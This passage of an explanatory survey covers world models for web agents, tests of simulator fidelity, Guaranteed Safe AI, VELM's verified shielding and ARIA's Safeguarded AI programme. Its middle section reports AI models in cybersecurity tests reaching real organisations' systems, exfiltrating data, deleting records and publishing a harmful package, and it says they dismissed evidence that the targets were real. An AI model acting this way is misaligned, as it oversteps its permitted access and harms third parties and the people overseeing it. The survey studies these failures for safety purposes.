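Tree search with real exploration worked best where it was possible, but it returned to an earlier page by resetting the sandbox and repeating all the actions that led there. On one sandbox site, it took 749 seconds per task, compared with 184 for WebDreamer. Gu and colleagues could not use it on live sites, because nobody can reset them. WebDreamer's lead on the live sites is fairly small in absolute terms, at five tasks out of 104 on Mind2Web-Live.

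Looking two or three steps ahead worked less well than looking one step ahead. In the later imagined steps, the language model tended to propose actions that were not available on the predicted page, which made every plan look promising. Simulating one click ahead can catch the button that places an order, but it may miss a choice that leads to trouble several steps later.

Gu and colleagues also tested the world models separately, on 141 situations from 44 tasks. With GPT-4o, the correct action scored at least as high as every wrong one in 81 per cent of situations. Only 52 per cent of tasks met this standard in every situation. Both figures overstate the model's accuracy because ties count as correct, so a model that led to the same score for every action would reach 100 per cent. The test also doesn't compare the predicted pages with the real ones.

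### When a plausible prediction leaves out the danger

WebDreamer always carries out one of its candidate actions, even if they are all bad. In *World-Model-Augmented Web Agents with Action Correction* (2026), the agent can reject all of its candidates. It then receives the rejected actions, with the reasons for rejecting them, and proposes new actions. *SafePred* (2026) adds explicit safety rules and predicts short-term and long-term risks. If it finds a serious risk, it reports the risk to the agent and prompts it to decide again.

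Both methods depend on predictions that contain the relevant facts. *Beyond Plausible Prediction* (Hu, Cristea and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent about to install a software update from an unverified source. A world model may correctly predict that the installation will succeed but omit that the source is unverified.

In the SafeWebWorld benchmark, a model predicts what an action would do and then decides whether to carry it out, ask the user or block it. People judged 86.1 per cent of 3,000 predictions from ten models to be plausible, but several of the models still made poor decisions. One carried out only 0.08 per cent of the unsafe actions but never asked the user when it should have. It apparently blocked those actions too, and a user would soon switch off a filter that blocks every unclear action.

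Hu and colleagues then trained models to preserve the security evidence in their predictions. The predicted evidence could improve substantially while decisions about asking and blocking got worse, so developers need to test the decisions as well as the predictions.

### Comparing an imitation with the real service

None of these results shows how often a simulated outcome matches the real one. For DreamGym, GPT-4o rated 100 runs on criteria such as consistency and factual errors, without checking what the real site would have done. *EnvSimBench* (2026) criticises earlier work on simulation with language models for lacking a measurable definition of fidelity. It breaks recorded runs into single steps and tests how well a simulator predicts the result of each.

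*MCP-Persona* (2026) compares its simulated versions of 14 tools from the workplace software Lark with 50 recorded interactions with the real tools, 25 of which had succeeded and 25 failed. For each recording, the simulator starts from a reconstruction of the state just before the action, so any difference between the simulated and real replies comes from the simulation.

Programs based on observed behaviour scored about three times as high on two measures of text similarity as programs based on documentation alone. The documentation-based programs produced generic error messages where the real service returns specific codes. An agent that practised with the generic messages might not know how to react to the real codes.

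A text similarity measure can still miss a serious error, since "payment sent" and "payment not sent" differ by one word. Fifty recordings are also too few to rule out a mismatch rate of about 6 per cent, even if they all match. The most harmful actions are the hardest to check, because testing the imitation against the live service would mean carrying them out, for example by sending real money to the wrong account.

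### Sandboxes with an open connection

A sandbox with real software avoids these errors, but it is safe only if it is sealed. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing machine-learning models. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, then reviewed 141,006 runs of its own cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that six of these runs gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations.

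In each test, Claude had to break into a fictional target and find a hidden piece of information. The instructions described the environment as a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the outside company that built the tests had left it connected.

Resetting the test machines could not undo what followed:

- In one incident, a model obtained login details and gained access to a database with several hundred rows of an organisation's data. It also deleted records. The organisation can change its passwords, but it can't reverse the exposure of the data.
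- In another, a model published a harmful software package in a public registry. The registry removed it after about an hour, but by then 15 real systems had run it.

The six runs amount to about one in 23,500. A tester who read 500 of the transcripts at random would have had about a 2 per cent chance of seeing any of them. According to Anthropic, the two organisations it had reached by then had not noticed the intrusions. Anthropic says that checking every route to the internet before the tests and monitoring the logs during the runs might have prevented them.

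In a September follow-up, Anthropic described a fourth case, from January 2026, that its first search had missed. A model accidentally made its own target unreachable and tried to abandon the task, but the command to do so failed because of another misconfiguration. The model later entered a third party's system. A wider scan of about 481 million transcripts found no further cases of similar severity.

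A model can also cause harm when its internet connection is intentional. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a test in which the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 access to the live internet. The model took a series of unauthorised actions there.

### What the models took to be real

In July, Anthropic said that its models had mostly treated the real systems as part of the exercise because they believed they were in a simulation. In September, it withdrew the strong form of this explanation, which had relied on what the models wrote in their reasoning. Further analysis suggested that the models tended to dismiss evidence that the systems were real. Anthropic now describes the behaviour as a mixture of biased reasoning and recklessness.

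Part of the new evidence comes from a kind of rewinding in which researchers restore a transcript up to a chosen point, change one piece of evidence and let the model continue. They can't restore the affected servers. Claude Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company, and the researchers compared four versions of its transcript. The table gives the percentage of continuations in which the model acted against the target. The last column counts only attempts to change something, get past access controls or scan the system.

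| Evidence added to the transcript | Any action | More intrusive action |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69 | 21 |
| A record showing a long-established business | 67 | 17 |
| A notice that access is not permitted | 23 | 2 |
| A forceful note to the model that access is prohibited | 0 | 0 |

Clear signs that the model had no permission made a difference, while more evidence that the company was real made almost none. The original test instructions did not state which systems were off limits, and this result suggests that such instructions should.

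Claude Mythos 5, the model that published the package, repeatedly described its surroundings as a simulation. Clearer signs that they were real hardly changed its actions, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. A third model stopped during the original test after concluding that its target was real, but when the researchers restarted it from earlier in the transcript, it usually continued the attack.

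Anthropic also recreated the situation with a simulated internet. Claude Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82 per cent of runs, compared with 31 per cent for Claude Opus 5 and 33 per cent for Claude Mythos 5.1, both newer models. In all the harmful runs, the model had described at least part of its surroundings as fake, which this time was true. Anthropic is therefore cautious about applying the results to the real world.

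The sim-to-real gap here includes how the agent reacts to signs that it is being tested. A model that takes more risks when it recognises a simulation will look more dangerous in the test than it is on live services. The survey of benchmarks found the opposite: more unsafe behaviour in the more realistic tests. A developer who sees a harm rate of 31 per cent in a simulated test therefore can't tell whether the rate on live services would be higher or lower.

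## Guaranteed Safe AI and proofs relative to a world model

Testers can miss a software agent's failures, whether they use a simulation or live services. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) argue that test results alone are too weak a basis for trusting safety-critical AI systems. They want developers to supply a quantitative guarantee of safety, and compare this with the strict certification of aircraft and nuclear power plants.

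Such a guarantee needs three components:

- A world model predicts what the system's actions would bring about.
- A safety specification defines in mathematical terms which effects are acceptable. For example, it might require that a car hits a pedestrian with a probability of at most one in a billion per hour of driving.
- A verifier checks the system against the specification, using the world model. The result is a proof, or an upper bound on the probability of a breach.

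The AI system can remain a black box, because the verifier only has to check its behaviour or its individual outputs. An untrusted AI system could also search for the proof. The search may be enormous, but a few hundred lines of code are enough to check the proof, and people can inspect those lines.

Dalrymple and colleagues grade verifiers on a scale from 0 to 10. Automated tests with domain randomisation reach level 3. Strong guarantees start at level 8, where the tester can calculate how much of the system's possible behaviour remains unchecked. Level 9 requires a proven upper bound on the probability of failure.

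### What the world model has to cover

The definition requires the world model to include every future effect that matters to the specification. Where feasible, the model should also overestimate these effects by allowing for more than can really happen.

Suppose a car's real braking distance at a certain speed varies between 38 and 42 metres. A verifier using a model that gives exactly 40 metres could prove that the car will stop before an obstacle 41 metres away, but the real car might still hit it. A model that gives a range of 35 to 45 metres is less precise, but a proof based on it holds for the real car.

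The same approach can handle people, whose behaviour is hard to predict. The model lists everything a pedestrian might do, without assigning probabilities, and the verifier has to check that the specification holds in every case. This can make the system extremely cautious. If any pedestrian might step out one metre ahead of the car, a car that brakes at 7 metres per second squared can pass people at no more than about 13 kilometres an hour to be able to stop in time, even with instant reactions.

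Overestimating only helps with effects that are in the model. An engineer can widen a range as a precaution, but has no similar way to allow for an effect nobody has thought of.

Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety they would give if they worked as intended.

| Level | World model |
|---|---|
| 0 | None, so the assumptions about the world are implicit in the system's training data and design |
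| 1 | A trained black-box simulator |
| 2 | A learned generator of causal models, which testers compare with models that people have made |
| 3 | Causal models with probabilities, fully audited by human experts |
| 4 | Models with a proof that they are sound simplifications of the laws of physics |
| 5 | None, because the specification has to hold in every possible world |

Large learned simulators such as Dreamer 4's world model belong at level 1, since nobody can determine their assumptions by inspecting billions of parameters. At the other end of the scale, an engineer can prove from a controller's code alone that it never requests more than 10 volts for a motor. The proof holds in every possible world, but it doesn't show that 10 volts is safe.

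To get from level 1 to level 3, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that language models could write world models as programs that experts can read. They see predictive accuracy as a main difficulty. They doubt that a model of human behaviour, in particular, can be both readable and highly accurate, so they suggest listing possible human behaviours instead.

### VELM learns formulas and checks every reachable state

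VELM, a small system from Wang and Zhu's *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning by Reachability Analysis over Learned Models*, contains all three components. It is designed for an agent that has to learn in an unknown environment. The specification is a set of safe states, such as a range of permitted positions and angles. The agent should stay in this set at every step, which is stricter than a limit on expected cost.

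VELM repeats the following steps:

1. Run the current policy in the environment and record what happens.
2. Fit a formula to the recordings. The computer searches through expressions made of state variables, actions, numbers, the four arithmetic operations, sines and cosines. For a cart that balances a pole, one of the formulas it found was: new position = old position + 0.02 × speed.
3. Add an error margin just wide enough to cover every recorded transition. The model now predicts a range of next states instead of a single one.
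4. Train a neural network as the policy, using rollouts in this model.
5. Build a simpler controller that imitates the network. At each step, its action is a weighted sum of the state variables plus a constant, with separate weights for each step of the run.
6. Compute all the states that the simple controller could reach in the model, and adjust its weights until they are all safe.

The last step is called reachability analysis. Suppose a cart should stay near the middle of a track, with a wall 15 centimetres from the middle on each side. The cart starts within 10 centimetres of the middle, and the model's error is at most 1 centimetre per step. If the controller does nothing, the cart may drift another centimetre at each step, so the set of reachable positions extends beyond the walls at the sixth step. If the controller moves the cart halfway back to the middle at each step, the set shrinks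 from 10 centimetres on either side to 6, then 4, then 3, and approaches 2, so the cart can never touch a wall in the model.

VELM needs the simple controller because reachability analysis is still very difficult for neural networks, and the computed sets quickly become far too large. The neural network chooses most actions in the environment, and a safety filter, or "shield", checks them. The shield allows the network's action if every next state possible under the model lies in one of the verified sets, and otherwise the simple controller acts.

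### Fewer unsafe steps, in simulators made of formulas

Wang and Zhu tested VELM on ten control tasks with five random seeds each. The "real" environment was a simulator in every task. They mainly compared VELM with SPICE, which also filters actions with a learned model. But SPICE uses a neural network as the model, approximates it with straight lines, and looks only about five steps ahead.

VELM took 99.7 per cent fewer unsafe steps than SPICE over the ten tasks. Its shield also interfered less. On the cart-pole task, it replaced 12 per cent of the network's actions, compared with 81 per cent for SPICE. In nine tasks, VELM earned about as much reward as SAC, a standard algorithm that ignored safety.

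The exception was LALO20, a model of a molecular network with seven state variables, where runs start close to the unsafe region. The shield replaced 49 per cent of actions there, and VELM earned less reward than SAC. Building the shields took 808 seconds, compared with 302 seconds for training the neural network. The method may therefore not scale to robots with many more variables.

The results are good evidence that checking a whole run in advance prevents accidents that a five-step check misses. However, VELM and SPICE also use different kinds of model, so the experiment doesn't show how much each difference contributed. The tasks suit VELM particularly well. The cart-and-pole simulator computes motion from equations with sines and cosines, so the search can nearly recover the simulator's program. A real tyre that suddenly loses its grip is harder to describe this way, and the error margin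 might have to be very wide.

VELM also starts without a known-safe policy. Its first policy is random and unshielded, and Wang and Zhu's definition of safe exploration exempts that policy. The later policies had nearly zero violations in training.

### Certainty about the model, and less about the world

Wang and Zhu prove that if the real next state always lies within the model's range, every state the shielded agent visits is safe. They then relax the condition. If the next state falls outside the range with probability less than δ, whatever the state and action, the agent is still safe at step t with probability at least

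(1 − δ)^t

With δ = 0.001, the guarantee is 82 per cent after 200 steps and 37 per cent after 1,000. A 99 per cent guarantee after 1,000 steps would require δ to be about 0.00001. Like the simulation lemma, the theorem gives only a weak guarantee for long tasks unless the model is extremely accurate.

δ has to come from data, not from the proof. Someone who tested a finished model on 300,000 new, independent transitions and found none outside the range could conclude with 95 per cent confidence that δ is at most 1 in 100,000 for transitions of that kind. VELM's own recordings can't be used for this test, because the margin is chosen to fit them. The theorem also requires the bound to hold for every state and action, including those no policy has tried yet.

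In the track example, suppose a draught pushes the real cart 10 centimetres to the right at every step. Starting from the middle, the cart moves to 10 centimetres. At the second step, the controller brings it halfway back, but the draught pushes it another 10 centimetres and it hits the wall. The proof is correct, but it assumes that the cart never moves more than 1 centimetre off course.

One of the ten tasks has a more realistic version of this problem. A car has to follow another car closely without hitting it, and the front car's acceleration is random within fixed limits. A finite margin can cover everything the front car does in the simulation, but on a real road that car might hit an obstacle and stop faster than in any recording.

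### Is the world too complicated to model?

Dalrymple and colleagues give three replies to the objection that no model of the world can be accurate enough, for example because small causes can have large and unpredictable effects.

They first point out that the model can include its own uncertainty, and the verifier can take it into account. Their example is the same calculation as VELM's, with ε as the largest probability that the model is wrong at any step. The guarantee then accounts for model error, but it may be too weak to be useful, and the developer still has to justify ε.

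Next, they argue that an AI system can only be a serious danger to humanity if it can reliably carry out complicated plans, and that this ability would itself show that sufficiently accurate models are possible. But a dangerous system only needs a model that is accurate enough for one harmful plan, while a verifier needs a model that covers every harmful plan. For level 3, people also have to be able to understand the verifier's model. Computer security has a similar imbalance. As ARIA, a British government research agency, notes in its call for projects *Safeguarded AI* (2026), defenders have to secure every entry point, while an attacker needs only one chain of weaknesses.

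Their third reply is that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This is an advantage because a regulator can challenge a written assumption. Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest that if nobody can model the world well enough to ensure that a system meets a specification, there is probably no other way to ensure it. Dejavu is a counterexample for some specifications, since its test bounds a policy's expected cost without a model of the environment. But the test needs so much real data that it could not certify that the chance of a catastrophe is as low as one in a billion.

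Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that even a perfect model of physical laws would not be enough. For example, whether a molecule is poisonous depends on the state of human cells, which scientists have to learn from data.

### Incomplete specifications

A proof can also be correct while the specification leaves out something important. It is easy to require that a cart stay on its track, but much harder to define what counts as harmful advice from a chatbot, because the harm depends on who follows the advice and in what circumstances.

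A designer can replace "harm" with something measurable, but an AI system that searches hard for a good score may find behaviour that scores well and is still harmful. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which the economist Charles Goodhart introduced in 1975: a measure that becomes a target stops being a good measure. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that a specification may therefore have to be highly accurate, especially for a system that is good at planning. Otherwise, the specification could fail in the same way as the reward in ReQueST's blocks task, which an agent could raise by pushing the blocks apart.

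Their main answer is to begin with narrow properties, such as that nobody can log in to a machine without the right credentials, or that a DNA synthesiser cannot produce certain pathogens. Some properties are also easier to state for a whole system than for its parts. Nobody can write down exactly what it means to recognise a pedestrian correctly in an image, but "the car does not hit anyone" is much easier to formalise.

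A proof of a narrow property is more credible but covers less. A synthesiser that provably refuses to make any pathogen on a list may still produce one that is not on it. Dalrymple and colleagues expect AI systems to help by proposing specifications, criticising them and finding cases where two versions differ. People would still have to decide which version describes what they want.

They add that most other approaches to AI safety also need a formal objective, so the problem is not specific to theirs. That is true, but an incomplete specification may do more damage when it comes with a proof, if users take "proven safe" to cover everything they care about.

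### Effects outside the model

Verified computer systems have failed because of effects that their models left out. Dalrymple and colleagues cite work by Mutlu and Kim (2019) on attacks that exploit the physical properties of hardware. A proof about a program normally assumes that a memory chip keeps the values stored in it. If an attacker can change those values by disturbing the chip, the proof no longer applies.

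One response is to extend the proofs to the hardware, with verified sensors, memory and processors that reveal any failure or tampering. Another is to monitor the system while it runs and switch to a backup if observations no longer fit the world model. The backup has to suit the task, since switching off the controller of a moving car would be dangerous. Developers can also approve a system for a limited period, which shortens the time the proof has to cover.

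A monitor would help in the draught example. After the first step the cart is 10 centimetres off course, outside the 1-centimetre margin. A backup controller that then moved it all the way back to the middle at each step would keep it 5 centimetres from the wall. But if the draught pushed the cart 20 centimetres at once, the cart would hit the wall before the monitor could react. Run-time monitoring works for changes that can be seen in time to act, so it can't replace a good model where the first deviation is already a disaster.

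The recent incidents with software agents show that unmodelled effects can be ordinary. ARIA's call for projects covers what it calls "pure cyber", meaning attacks that send data to a system and make its code misbehave. It excludes wrongly configured systems, deception of staff and compromised software suppliers. ARIA estimates that pure cyber accounts for 30 to 40 per cent of the cost of cyberattacks. A proof that the sandbox software had no bugs would not have covered the misunderstanding that left Anthropic's test environment connected to the internet.

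### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

ARIA, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, set out to put these ideas into practice with a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI. The programme started in mid-2024 under Dalrymple and runs until the end of 2027. It originally aimed to show that advanced AI could be useful in safety-critical work under mathematical guarantees, and so build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind a verified "gatekeeper".

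The programme has since changed course. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that he stopped an £18 million project to develop specialised machine-learning systems because general models were improving so quickly that he expected many of the necessary abilities to arrive without it. ARIA moved the money to software tools for writing models and specifications and for checking proofs. Ammann, who has succeeded Dalrymple as director, adds in *Safeguarded AI*, the revised plan of May 2026, that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely.

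The change also affected the part of the programme closest to reinforcement learning. Nine teams had begun to prepare applications, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025). One, SAGEflex, works on safety specifications for reinforcement learning on the power grid. These first projects will run to their planned end, but ARIA cancelled the second round of funding for physical systems and made cybersecurity the main focus instead.

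ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme page now lists eight cybersecurity projects, whose aims range from containing AI agents to protecting code on Android devices. The page does not report a finished system with a quantitative safety guarantee. Its most detailed result for a physical application is from a team working on pharmaceutical supply chains. The team interviewed more than 80 professionals, built mathematical models of the processes and identified promising uses. This is preparation for a guarantee, and the team is still building and testing solutions with industrial partners.

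The case for cybersecurity rests mainly on work outside the programme. In HACMS, an earlier project of the American defence research agency DARPA, vehicles with verified software, including a helicopter, withstood determined attacks by expert testers. The obstacle was the amount of labour that verification required. According to ARIA's call, verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took about 27 person-years for 9,300 lines of code, or roughly 340 lines per person-year.

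AI may reduce this cost considerably. The call cites a benchmark of 12,504 specifications on which language models produced code with a valid proof for 82 per cent of tasks in one programming language, 44 per cent in another and 27 per cent in a third. UA.News reports in *Google DeepMind formally verifies part of Signal protocol* that Google DeepMind used AI agents in a four-week project to prove security properties for parts of the Signal messaging protocol. The proofs correctly failed on older versions with known faults. The project did not cover the whole Signal app.

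ARIA acknowledges in its call that specifications and lists of possible attacks may be incomplete and that assumptions may fail in use, so it plans for teams to work in eight-week cycles. Each team spends six weeks building and verifying a component, an independent group spends a week trying to break it, and the team spends the last week studying the results and choosing its next target. If the attackers succeed against a component with a valid proof, they will have found an error in the specification or the assumptions.

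These projects verify software that AI helps to write, but they don't provide a guarantee for the AI system itself. According to the Singapore Consensus, a 2025 statement of research priorities in AI safety, current methods cannot give strong assurance for frontier systems, the most capable general-purpose models. Ammann's plan doesn't require blind trust in such models, because a small program can check their proofs. But she writes that the benefit still depends on how reliable the models are, and lists as an open question whether they will remain reasonably steerable until 2030.
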